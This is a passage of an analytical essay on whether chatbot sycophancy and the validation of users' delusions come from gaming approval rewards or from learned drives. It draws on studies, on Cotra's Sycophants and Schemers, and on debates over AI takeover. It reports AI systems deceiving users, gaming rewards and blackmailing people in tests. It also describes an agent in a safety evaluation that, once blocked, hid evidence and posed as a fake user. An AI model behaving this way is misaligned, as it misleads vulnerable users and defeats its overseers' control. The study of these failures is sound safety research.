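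Warmth can therefore increase false validation without a further round of approval training. But all five models had already been through their developers' usual training, which may have taught them to associate warmth with agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the association could come from human conversation, or from raters who preferred warmth to correctness. Repeating the experiment on models that had never learned from preferences would help separate these two explanations. GPT-4o may also have softened some facts when it rewrote the replies, and the researchers compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals.

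Approval may be one reason commercial chatbots are warm. Meta's assistant became more cheerful when its training gave more weight to users' heart reactions. If warmth also makes a chatbot more likely to agree, users who reward a friendly tone can make it validate false beliefs more often, even if they never prefer a false answer.

### AI judges and written rules

In the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues on AI-written grading rules, an AI judge rather than people rated the model's answers during training. The researchers picked 20 values from 3,602 that appear in real conversations with AI. The judge scored several answers to each prompt under the rules for one value, and training favored the answers that scored above the group's average.

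At the end of training, the model agreed inappropriately with 39.88% of the test messages when the rules favored these values, 36.93% when they favored the opposite values, and 37.89% when they favored neither. Rules chosen to cause trouble therefore raised the rate by only about two percentage points compared with a neutral judge.

Some values had larger effects. For supportiveness, the difference between the rules and their opposite was 5.98 points. Its rules rewarded answers that "validate their views" and penalized those that "challenge the user's position". The judge's rules for user-centricity rewarded answers that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation", which is reasonable when the subject is the user's taste in music but not when the user believes they can see the future.

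This training used no direct approval signal, because nobody had to say which answers they liked. But human approval may still have influenced it indirectly. Claude Opus wrote the rules, and it had probably learned what supportiveness means partly from answers that people preferred. It could also have learned this from ordinary language, where supporting people often means taking their side. The experiment can't distinguish these origins. That would require rules and judgments from a model never trained on human preferences.

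A developer could stop using clicks and human comparisons and still reward agreement through its AI judges. However, people can read the written rules that these judges use. The rules for social harmony, for example, plainly include an instruction to avoid correcting users. A similar tendency in a million clicks is harder to detect because it isn't visible in any single thumbs-up.

### Profiles, memory and role-play

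A model can be more agreeable in one conversation than in another even after training ends. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured this in 14 models from five companies. They wrote 3,298 messages for fictional users, each with a claim that might lead a chatbot to agree. The models answered each message on its own and then again after different kinds of background text, such as a one-paragraph profile of the user or a conversation of about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

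| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Profile of the same user | +6.97 |
| Profile of a different user | Little change |
| Long conversation about math and science | −1.45 |
| Long conversation with personal content, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile of the same user, then the math and science conversation | +2.42 |
| Profile of the same user, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |

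A matching profile made all 14 models more agreeable, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement already ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so the choice of model mattered more than the profile.

Memory features can supply the same kind of information automatically, which may be why OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. But the researchers put invented profiles directly before the message, whereas the information in a real memory may be sparse, wrong or irrelevant to the question.

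The table is also evidence against the idea that length alone makes long conversations increase agreement, since the long conversation about math and science slightly reduced it. However, the researchers wrote the background text in advance, so they couldn't observe a model building on its own earlier agreement. If an assistant has already called the user a genius twenty times in a conversation, a likely continuation is that it does so again. This kind of drift can happen without any reward for approval. It fits Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's own earlier endorsements were the strongest influence across whole conversations.

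Some models drift less than others. Raters who read test conversations for *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) noted that GPT-4o "would become more and more sycophantic" in one of them. A rater wrote that GPT-5 had "de-escalated the user's more delusional impulses" in another conversation. In a different case, however, GPT-5 kept entertaining a user's ideas when it could have shut them down. These remarks concern individual conversations, but they suggest that drift depends on how developers train a model as well as on how language models work.

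Role-play can lead a chatbot to endorse claims it would otherwise question, because the user has asked it to play someone who believes them. Moore and colleagues describe a user who became attached to a character while writing a screenplay and had the chatbot play that character. Another user began by asking for career advice and was later planning a wedding with one of the chatbot's characters. A third asked for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards and pasted it into new conversations, and the chatbot told this user, "You built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding."

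Instruction-following explains why the chatbot started playing a character in such conversations, but it explains less well why the chatbot later presented the fiction as a discovery about itself. Training for approval might have contributed to this, since few people enjoy hearing that a character they love was only a game.

Approval may also have shaped how strongly models react to personal information. The simulated therapist trained by Williams and colleagues learned from approval alone to treat users differently according to notes about their character. A profile could have such a large effect on commercial chatbots because of approval, or because people in the text these models imitate adapt to whoever they are talking to. Measuring the effect in the same model before and after preference training would help distinguish these explanations.

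### Spirals, recursion and awakening

In 2025, GPT-4o's delusional conversations with many users returned to the same few themes: recursion, spirals and an AI that awakens. If a reward for agreement were the only cause, the themes should have varied as much as the users did.

The fullest description is *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 essay based on a search through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts. Users announced that their chatbot had awakened, and they posted long manifestos about spirals and machine consciousness, largely written by the chatbot. Many were decorated with alchemical symbols. The vast majority of these cases began with GPT-4o. The essay reports almost none before January 2025, a few over the next few months and a surge in early April.

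The surge came before the sycophantic update of late April and before April 10, when ChatGPT began to draw on users' past conversations, so neither change could have caused it. The essay suggests that an update on March 27 was responsible. That update was probably GG, one of the versions that Altman called too sycophantic, so approval may have played a part. But the dates come only from people who chose to post, and some of them may have been copying one another.

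Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, call April 2025 an unintentional natural experiment because people in these communities describe it as a turning point. They add that nobody has yet measured the size of any increase. Even a measured increase would be hard to attribute to sycophancy, because chatbot memory was introduced the same month.

Shared sources can explain why the themes were so similar more easily than approval can. Pollak and colleagues point out that people and language models draw on the same religious, philosophical and fictional writing. Delusions also have recurring themes, such as being part of something bigger or living in a simulation. If a user wonders whether a chatbot is conscious, and the model was trained on many stories about conscious machines, their conversation could arrive at the idea that the chatbot has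 awakened without either persuading the other.

Models can reach these themes without a human user to please. Pollak and colleagues cite evidence that some models drift toward them when left to talk to each other, and the essay connects this with a "spiritual bliss" state observed in two Claude models. The themes therefore don't depend on a user's reactions at the time. Training may still have contributed, since two models that had learned to be agreeable might keep raising each other's enthusiasm.

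Users also spread the themes. They share "seed" prompts designed to awaken a chatbot, and when the essay's author tried a few on GPT-5, about half produced the intended sort of character. Some users publish manifestos so that future models will train on them, which could plausibly work. Pollak and colleagues report that academics invented an eye disease in 2024 and posted two obviously bogus papers about it, after which chatbots described it to users as real. Such feedback could sustain the spirals in later models, but it hardly explains how the first ones arose.

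Reward training can also favor specific content that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often. OpenAI had trained them to adopt a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward for this personality favored answers that mentioned such creatures. Nerdy answers made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The mentions then spread to answers without the personality, and OpenAI found many more of them in the examples used to train GPT-5.5.

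The goblins came from a reward for a playful style, not from users' approval, but approval could have favored spirals in the same way. If people liked answers with a mystical tone, and those answers often mentioned recursion, training would have made the word more common even if no one cared about it. OpenAI traced the goblins by comparing rewards for answers to the same task that did and did not mention them. A similar comparison for GPT-4o could show whether its rewards favored talk of awakening. Without one, approval better explains why GPT-4o went along with users who believed in an awakening than why it so often brought up the idea on its own.

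## Proxy gaming and learned wants as two readings

Even if rewarding approval did cause some of the false validation in commercial chatbots, it would still be unclear what kind of failure this was. It could be an ordinary case of a system scoring well on a flawed measure. Yudkowsky and Soares see it as an early sign that training gives AI systems drives nobody chose. The two readings answer different questions, and both can be true of the same chatbot.

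Proxy gaming means scoring well on a measure in ways its designers did not intend, because the measure differs from what they care about. Write $R$ for the reward and $U$ for how good an answer really is by the designers' standards. Proxy gaming is clearest when training changes the base policy into a policy $\pi$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] > \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[R] \quad \text{while} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] < \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[U]$$

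In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, the version that earned the most hearts also scored lowest on helpfulness, which is close to proxy gaming. The definition of proxy gaming applies whatever the model is trying to do, and even if it isn't trying to do anything.

A learned want is a goal-like disposition, produced by training, that steers behavior across situations, including ones where it departs from the designers' aim. It needn't involve feelings. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss interpretationism, the view that a system has desires if and only if attributing desires to it explains its behavior well. On this view, even very simple creatures can have desires without being conscious or intelligent. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations of the world and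 dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions for having such representations.

A want is more flexible than a habit. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) counts a model as intending an outcome if it chooses an option that leads to that outcome and, when the context changes, switches to another option that also leads to it. The smallest models it tested scored lowest on intending to be helpful and harmless. By a similar standard, a chatbot that praises every excited user has a habit, while one that praises or teases each user depending on what they enjoy behaves more as if it wanted their approval.

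### Where the mismatch lies and what the model learned

Outer misalignment is a mismatch between the designers' aim and the reward. Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the reward and what the model learned to do out of habit or pursue as a goal. Either mismatch can produce a habit or a goal.

| | The model learns a habit | The model learns a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Outer: the reward itself favors some false validation | Raters prefer agreement even when the user is wrong, and the model learns to agree with anyone who sounds confident | Raters prefer agreement even when the user is wrong, and the model learns to work out what each user hopes to hear |
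| Inner: the reward favors only good answers | Raters reward agreement only when the user is right, but almost every user in training is right, so the model learns to agree with anyone who sounds confident | Raters reward only accurate answers, which happen to please users in training, and the model learns to please users even when accuracy would disappoint them |

A chatbot might tell an excited inventor that a faster-than-light engine will work out of either a habit or a goal, and it could have learned either one from biased or sound ratings. If the ratings were biased, the answer is proxy gaming, and if the chatbot learned a goal from them, it is also a learned want. If the ratings were sound, the answer is not proxy gaming, because it would lose reward if anyone rated it. A goal learned from sound ratings is still a learned want, but a habit learned from them is neither, only a pattern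 that the model has extended too far.

Training could also produce a mixture of the two. Williams and colleagues rewarded models for nudging simulated users toward risky choices, and some of those models went on to lie about bookings, which no one had rewarded. The nudging came from a flawed reward, but the lying came from how the models generalized.

A developer with a saved reward model could check part of this by writing a validating and a correcting reply to each of several real delusional conversations and comparing the scores. If the validating replies scored higher, the reward would be the cause. If the corrections scored higher and the chatbot validated anyway, the cause would have to be something else, such as overgeneralization, imitation or another part of the reward. The check is harder when the signal is users' clicks, since there may be no fact about how a user would have rated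 an answer they never saw.

Outer misalignment can occur even when raters aren't foolish. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means. People value encouragement, for example, partly because it usually helps them get something done, but a model rewarded for encouragement gets the same reward when the project is hopeless.

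### Cotra's sycophants

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra described a hypothetical model she called a Sycophant, which pursues human approval. She contrasted it with a Schemer, which pursues some other goal and behaves well only as long as that helps. A commenter asked whether Sycophants were a case of outer or inner misalignment, since either seemed possible. The misalignment would be outer if training rewarded approval directly. It would be inner if the developers specified a sensible objective but the model learned to pursue approval because training finds that goal more easily.

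Cotra replied that she had imagined an outer failure, because she assumed developers would use naive reinforcement learning from human feedback. Her Sycophants therefore combine the two readings, since a flawed reward gives them a real goal. The commenter's point still matters in practice, because a developer who knew that a chatbot seeks approval still wouldn't know whether to fix the ratings or look for a problem in how the model generalizes.

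Being a Sycophant in Cotra's sense is also different from giving sycophantic answers. A Sycophant pursues approval, so it would correct people if those it was trying to please liked being corrected. But a model can give sycophantic answers out of habit, without pursuing anything.

### The case for proxy gaming

The argument that false validation is proxy gaming can be set out in five steps.

1. Developers want answers that are true and good for the user.
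2. Part of the reward depends on how much people like an answer.
3. People like some answers that endorse false beliefs better than answers that correct them.
4. Training makes highly rewarded answers more likely, whatever earned them the reward.
5. So training makes some false validation more likely, unless another part of the reward outweighs this.

The third step is true for some people and topics, especially personal topics, but false for others. The fourth describes how reinforcement learning works. The qualification in the conclusion is the weak point, because OpenAI has not published the weights it gave to different signals in GPT-4o. Without those weights, we can learn from the argument how false validation could arise, but not how much of it arose this way.

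The argument also explains how a chatbot can condemn false validation and then engage in it. People like a sensible answer when they ask whether a chatbot should encourage delusions, and some also like being told that their own theory is brilliant. If training rewards both answers, a model can learn both, and nothing in the process forces the two to be consistent.

In a June 2025 New York Times report quoted in Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Tells Users to Alert the Media*, Yudkowsky himself suggested that OpenAI might have primed ChatGPT to entertain delusions by optimizing it for "engagement". Longreads quotes his remark that, to a corporation, a human slowly going insane looks like "an additional monthly user." If he is right, the fault lies at least partly in what the company selected for.

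### The case for drives nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Soares use the same behavior to make a different argument on their page about AI-induced psychosis, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*.

1. Chatbots affirm that they should not push people toward psychosis, and can describe how to avoid it.
2. They do it anyway, and they kept doing it for months while their developers tried to stop them.
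3. So ignorance is not the cause, and something other than the norms they affirm steers their behavior.
4. Their developers did not intend this.
5. So "you don't get what you train for", which would be disastrous in a much more powerful system.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a man named John who agrees that inflaming psychosis is bad, and that telling a pre-psychotic person they are a genius uncovering the secrets of the universe is the sort of thing that inflames it. He then tells his pre-psychotic friends exactly that. Yudkowsky and Soares would urge people not to give John great power, regardless of why he does it or how many other people he helps. They use the example to answer people who say that chatbots are harmless in most conversations, or that the users who became psychotic were already vulnerable, since John's conduct would be bad even if most of his conversations were harmless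 and his friends were already vulnerable.

They don't claim that chatbots plan to cause psychosis. They note that when ChatGPT has a hedge fund manager under its influence, it doesn't try to persuade him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it. They see local behaviors that push users toward psychosis but no consistent strategy for producing more of it.

They do not reject the approval explanation either. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the supplement, says that training often reinforced language models for flattering users, and compares the result to a squirrel's compulsion to hoard nuts. Squirrels that hoarded survived more winters, so the compulsion spread, but a squirrel can hoard without any idea of winter or of passing on its genes. A chatbot might likewise have acquired an impulse to flatter that "goes off the rails" when a user is at risk of psychosis. Such an impulse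 is closer to a habit than to a goal, so at least in this passage their "drives" include dispositions that fall short of a learned want.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest on the same page that the training data are ambiguous, because being helpful and getting people to say you are helpful fit the data equally well. In practice, they say, models have learned to do whatever earns a thumbs-up. But if raters sometimes prefer a pleasing falsehood to a helpful correction, the data in those cases favor the falsehood. Validating false beliefs would then be an outer failure rather than the inner failure that ambiguous data would imply.

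The slogan "you don't get what you train for" is ambiguous. If "what you train for" means the developers' aim, the slogan describes false validation well, since OpenAI didn't want ChatGPT to feed delusions. If it means the reward, the slogan may be wrong in this case, because a model that flatters people after training on their approval is doing roughly what training rewarded. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay by the founders of Mechanize, argues for the opposite slogan, "You do get what you train for." Its example is that a person raised in a culture that considers lending at interest immoral will very likely come to agree. Both slogans can be true of a chatbot that learned to flatter because its raters favored flattery.

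### Whether the model knows better

Much of the case for unintended drives depends on the claim that the model knows better, and the obvious evidence for that claim is the model's own statements. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that a chatbot's insistence that it is friendly is very weak evidence about its internal state, because developers trained it until it said such things. A skeptic could apply the same warning to the model's statements about psychosis and conclude that it has only learned which sentences people approve of.

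The two positions are compatible if knowledge is separate from motivation. A student who can explain why plagiarism is wrong understands the rule but may still break it. A chatbot that can explain in detail how flattery feeds a delusion, and apply the explanation to cases it hasn't seen, has more than a memorized sentence. The second chatbot in Allan Brooks's case did something like this, but without the earlier conversation as context. It is less clear whether a model still uses that knowledge after weeks of excited conversation. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that ChatGPT may in some sense temporarily forget it or have trouble accessing it.

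*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between what a model appears to believe and what it tells people. The term comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. In simulated shopping conversations, the assistant had information about each product that the customer couldn't see. The customer wanted a particular feature, and the researchers varied whether the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had it, showed that it didn't, or left this unclear. They compared two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, with versions trained to maximize customers' immediate satisfaction. A separate language model classified the assistant's claims.

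The table gives the share of answers in which Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's information said | Original model | After training for satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The trained model usually promised the feature even when its own information ruled it out. Evaluators gave more than 80% of the trained model's responses the top satisfaction rating. Promises also became much more common when the model had no information, where knowing better means recognizing that the information is missing.

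To see whether training had confused the model about the facts, Liang and colleagues also asked it multiple-choice questions and took the probability of its answer as its belief. Write $p$ for the probability it gives to a statement being true, and let $y$ be 1 if it tells the customer that the statement is true and 0 if it says it is false. Their Bullshit Index is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|, \qquad r(p,y) = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

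where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average beliefs behind claims of "true" and "false", $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and $q$ is the share of claims that say "true". The quantity $r$ is a correlation. An honest model has $r$ near 1, and a model that systematically says the opposite of what it believes has $r$ near −1. Both have an index near 0, because their claims depend closely on their beliefs. An index near 1 means that the claims have little to do with the beliefs.

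Suppose a model claims "true" half the time and $\sigma_p$ is 0.35. If its average belief is 0.8 when it claims "true" and 0.3 when it claims "false", the index is about 0.29. If the averages are 0.6 and 0.5, the index is about 0.86.

Training for satisfaction raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model becomes "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than it becomes confused about it. This is the best evidence here that training on approval can separate what a model says from what it knows, and it supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that ignorance is not the cause.

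A multiple-choice answer is an indirect measure of belief, since it is still an answer and training may have affected it too. The trained model's claims also remained somewhat sensitive to the facts, since it still promised the feature less often when its information ruled the feature out. And a model that said yes to almost every customer out of habit would also get a high index, so the result shows a gap between belief and claim but not its cause.

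Measurements of a model's internal activity avoid the first problem because they don't depend on what the model says about itself. Vennemeyer and colleagues' measurements suggest that a model can track whether a claim is true even when it agrees with a false one. However, this finding concerns knowledge of simple facts rather than of the norm that John affirms. A similar measurement during a long delusional conversation would show whether the model still represents the user's belief as false while endorsing it.

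### Whether saying one thing and doing another shows a want

John is disturbing because people expect a person's statements and actions to come from a single character. If he says one thing and does another, he is a hypocrite, weak-willed, or hiding a motive. A chatbot's two answers come from the same parameters but different prompts, and training may have rewarded them separately. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, training on simulated approval was enough to make a chatbot recommend drugs while condemning the practice.

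Let $E$ be the observation that a chatbot condemns false validation and also engages in it. How strongly $E$ supports a learned goal over a learned habit depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(E \mid \text{goal})}{P(E \mid \text{habit})}$$

If approval training would produce the contradiction between a model's stated norm and its behavior about equally often under proxy gaming and under learned wants, the contradiction hardly favors either reading. It does count against a third possibility, that the model is firmly committed to the norm and acts on it everywhere.

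A model selected for approval doesn't necessarily want approval, as Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) explains. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot is rewarded for putting trash in a can, training strengthens its ways of recognizing and picking up trash, which needn't include any thought of reward. Turner imagines that the robot always does this in a room with blue walls. Nobody would expect it to seek out blue walls, even though they accompanied every reward, and he sees no better reason to expect it to seek the reward. Evolution likewise selected animals for passing on their genes without producing animals that care about that above all else.

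The essay counts a model as a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. A chatbot that flatters people does not meet this definition just by flattering them, however much reward it received in training. It would have to prefer, for example, a high score with an unimpressed user over a low score with a delighted one.

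But Turner's argument allows for other learned wants. He expects trained agents to value things that accompanied reward in training, as the robot might value getting trash into the can. For a chatbot, those things could include a grateful user, a cheerful exchange or agreement itself. His doubts therefore apply more to score-seeking, where a model pursues whatever it believes its grader rewards, than to pursuit of the user's approval. They also partly support Yudkowsky and Soares, who likewise hold that selecting for something doesn't reliably produce a mind that pursues it.

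He adds that he had not yet analyzed reinforcement learning that starts from a language model already trained on human text. This could matter a great deal, because the robot has to discover everything from scratch, whereas a language model has read many descriptions of flatterers, salespeople and students trying to please a teacher. If the model sometimes reasons about what will please a reader, reward can strengthen that reasoning from the start.

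The behavior of trained models gives some support to both readings. Meta's assistant, which answered a user's gibberish with goodbyes, seems to have learned a habit. Supposing that the simulated therapist wanted approval explains fairly well why it adapted its advice to gullible users, and by Lederman and Mahowald's description of interpretationism, that could be enough for it to count as wanting approval. Separate habits, each triggered by a different kind of user, could also explain the adaptation. Distinguishing these explanations requires situations in which a habit and a goal would lead to different answers.

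### Whether the want is alien

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that chatbots have "weird, alien drives". *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* lists the sycophantic ChatGPT update and the psychosis cases as evidence for this, along with models that cheated on coding tasks or blackmailed people in tests. They write that ChatGPT may pursue a particular kind of user satisfaction or an upbeat cadence in users' replies, but they think a mix of things too peculiar for anyone to guess is more likely.

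Barnett and colleagues reply that humans show every behavior on this list, including flattery, cheating and blackmail, so the evidence fits "human drives" better. They also object that no observation seems to count against the theory, because Yudkowsky and Soares treat bad behavior as a sign of strange drives but dismiss good behavior as a product of training. They compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

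The objection is strong in the case of sycophancy. Yudkowsky and Soares write that models learned to chase thumbs-up clicks "just as theory has predicted for decades", and Cotra described approval-seeking models in 2021. Since theorists predicted sycophancy and it is familiar in people, it is poor evidence that training produces drives too peculiar to guess.

It is less clear that the behavior is entirely human. Many people flatter, but few would spend a month assuring an acquaintance that he couldn't die. *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* observes that GPT-4o would play Rasputin's ghost for a user who really wanted it to, but gravitated on its own toward recursion and a triangle symbol. These themes are odder than flattery, but they probably draw heavily on human writing, so the only evidence of something alien is a small part of the behavior, and its origin is uncertain.

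In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk and was about to join Anthropic, takes a position between the two sides. He notes that language models learn human concepts such as helpfulness and honesty early in training, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. Evolution could not shape human motives through a concept of genetic fitness, because early humans had no such concept. He thinks that people worried about AI often count strange behavior as evidence that alignment is hard without counting good behavior in new situations as evidence that it is easier. He also writes that most of the worrying behavior so far has served goals that people can understand, such as completing a task. Still, he finds it quite plausible that the motives of current models would turn out to be strange if researchers understood them.

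One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum called the dispute a red herring. The reader argued that a superintelligent person could be dangerous too, because people's preferences also conflict. Similarly, a drive for approval may be human and predictable, but nobody wanted ChatGPT to have it, and explaining why a chatbot feeds delusions doesn't make it safe. Barnett and colleagues partly agree. They count sycophancy and reward hacking, another name for proxy gaming, among the most plausible future risks from AI, but they reject the argument that such problems lead to human extinction.

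### What is left of the argument

The approval explanation weakens three parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. If the reward favored flattery, flattery is not a sign that training produces unpredictable drives. Explaining why a chatbot says one thing and does another no longer requires a hidden drive. Developers may also be able to trace the failure to particular ratings and weights, which is more encouraging than if it came from some unknown part of the model's generalization.

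Other parts of the argument still hold. Developers did train a widely used system that acted against their intentions, and its ability to state the right norm did not protect users. The explanation also does not rule out a learned want, since optimizing for approval is one of the more obvious ways to produce a model that pursues approval. OpenAI's difficulty in removing the behavior is a separate issue from what caused it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to suppress the visible symptoms without fixing the underlying problem, and whether that forecast is right depends on what later training achieved.

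An argument from chatbots to catastrophe needs premises that false validation can't support. Carlsmith reconstructs the book's central argument in four parts: current methods give AI systems a tangle of strange drives; the world such systems most want is worthless to humans; superintelligent ones could take over and get what they want; so building them would be disastrous. Evidence about flattery bears almost entirely on the first claim, about strange drives.

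Carlsmith doubts the rest of the argument for reasons that also apply to approval. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that at least one of an AI's many drives will probably be insatiable, giving it a reason to seize power. Carlsmith answers that the AI may still decide against it, because its aversion to seizing power or to failing may be stronger. He adds that an AI might not have many drives, and might care only about some correlate of reward. A chatbot that wanted only approval would be an example.

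More generally, he thinks an AI can have odd motives and still be safe if it reliably follows instructions and refuses opportunities to take control. Image classifiers, for instance, make mistakes no human would make but can be dependable enough to use. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems to reject power over humans if they have strange drives. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares only in that he thinks it might work.

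Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, is similarly alarmed, but his argument doesn't rely on alien drives. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." He and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton are both concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the scoring. Hinton added that producing answers people like is not the same as pursuing the goals people intended. A warning about takeover can therefore start from proxy gaming, and it becomes more serious if a capable model also learns to pursue the score.

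Christiano's example was a Claude agent in a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, it posted malicious code on GitHub. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent hid evidence of what it had done and created a second identity, posing as an ordinary user, to argue that the request was reasonable. An agent that finds new methods when someone blocks its old ones seems much more goal-directed than a chatbot that tells an inventor what he hopes to hear. But the agent's goal was apparently to complete the challenge, and pleasing the maintainer was only a means to it. The case therefore supports the general worry about learned goals without showing that approval training produces them.

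Paul Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, according to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview two days after Field's report. Beyond that, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board and was speaking as a private citizen.

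## Where the two readings predict different behavior

The labels "proxy gaming" and "learned want" are too imprecise to predict what a chatbot will do in a situation that nobody rated. That depends on what the model learned, and there are at least four possibilities.

The model may have learned a habit of agreeing, so that certain cues, such as an excited or defensive tone, set off agreement regardless of the result. It may be pursuing the user's approval, choosing whatever answer it expects the user to like. It may be score-seeking, meaning it pursues whatever it takes its grader to reward. The grader can be a person, a reward model or a program that checks answers, and it may reward answers the user wouldn't like. Or the model may have some other drive that approval happened to reinforce, such as a pull toward mystical themes or cheerful replies. Yudkowsky and Soares think a mixture of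 such drives is most likely.

Any of these could make a chatbot tell an excited inventor that a faster-than-light engine will work. His excitement could trigger the habit, the answer would please him, past graders may have rewarded similar answers, and the engine leads easily to talk of cosmic destiny. All except the habit are learned wants. A reward that favors false validation could have produced all four, so proxy gaming is compatible with each.

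The table shows how they would differ in less familiar situations.

| Situation | Habit of agreeing | Want for the user's approval | Score-seeking | Another drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is there to approve | Agrees with anything that resembles a user's message | Agrees less once it recognizes that nobody will react | Depends on whether it suspects that a grader is present | Follows the drive anyway |
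| The user plainly wants correction | Agrees, unless training tied correction to such requests | Corrects the user | Corrects the user if it thinks the grader rewards this | Corrects the user unless the drive gets in the way |
| A new way to win approval appears, which training never rewarded | Ignores it | Uses it | Uses it only if it expects a higher score | Ignores it unless it serves the drive |
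| The model learns of a new taste in its grader, which users don't share | Doesn't change | Doesn't change | Adopts the taste | Doesn't change |
| Acting now would secure approval in later conversations | Doesn't act | Acts if the want extends beyond the current conversation | Acts only if it cares about later scores | Acts only if this serves the drive |

Real models may not fit just one reading. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that the same model might rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reason about its grader in coding tasks.

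### Why familiar conversations can't separate a habit from a want

A sufficiently detailed habit matches a want in every familiar case. Let $a(x,y)$ be the approval that answer $y$ would win in conversation $x$. A model that wants approval, and predicts it well, gives the answer

$$y_{\text{want}}(x) = \arg\max_y\, a(x,y)$$

Now imagine a model that doesn't predict approval at all but has a stored response to each kind of conversation it met in training. If training has already selected the response that wins the most approval in each case, then $y_{\text{habit}}(x) = y_{\text{want}}(x)$ for every familiar $x$. Write $W$ for the want, $H$ for the habit and $D$ for the observed behavior. By Bayes' rule,

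$$\frac{P(W \mid D)}{P(H \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid W)}{P(D \mid H)} \cdot \frac{P(W)}{P(H)}$$

When $D$ contains only familiar conversations, the first factor on the right is 1, so even a million chat logs would not change the odds. In an unfamiliar conversation, the model with the want works out a new answer, while the model with the habit uses the stored case that looks most similar. If the want makes a particular result 80% likely and the habit makes it 20% likely, each independent observation of that result multiplies the odds in favor of the want by 4, and five observations multiply them by about 1,000.

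Familiar cases therefore can't favor either reading, and the only remaining question is which was more likely to begin with. A want might seem more likely because it covers every kind of user with one rule. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, makes a similar argument about models that pursue reward: training may favor a simple goal because a goal that applies in many contexts is reinforced more often. But the essay also allows for "kludges", collections of narrower motives that together earn just as much reward, and a language model has room for a great many such motives.

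A test conversation must be new, and its surface cues must point to a different answer from the one that would win approval. If both point to the same answer, the habit of following those cues will also give the right response.

### Users who welcome correction

The Meta study of sycophancy contains the largest comparison between users who want agreement and users who want criticism. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave each test message one of three levels of openness. A user with low openness is defensive, signals a desire for validation or treats the matter as settled. A user with high openness invites criticism, reflects on the claim or poses it as an open question. A user with medium openness sends mixed signals, such as asking for feedback but resisting it. Each level had about 1,100 messages, and none of them contained a claim that deserved simple agreement.

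The table gives the percentage of answers with inappropriate agreement when the models saw only the message. The average covers all 14 models.

| Model | Low openness | Medium openness | High openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.9 | 37.4 | 36.3 |
| Grok-4 | 65.9 | 38.2 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o | 45.3 | 20.1 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Average | 34.2 | 16.6 | 14.0 |

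On average, the models behave as we would expect if they were optimized for approval. They agree more often with people who would resent a correction than with people who ask for one. Claude 4.5 Sonnet shows the opposite order, but its rates are so low that the differences involve few answers.

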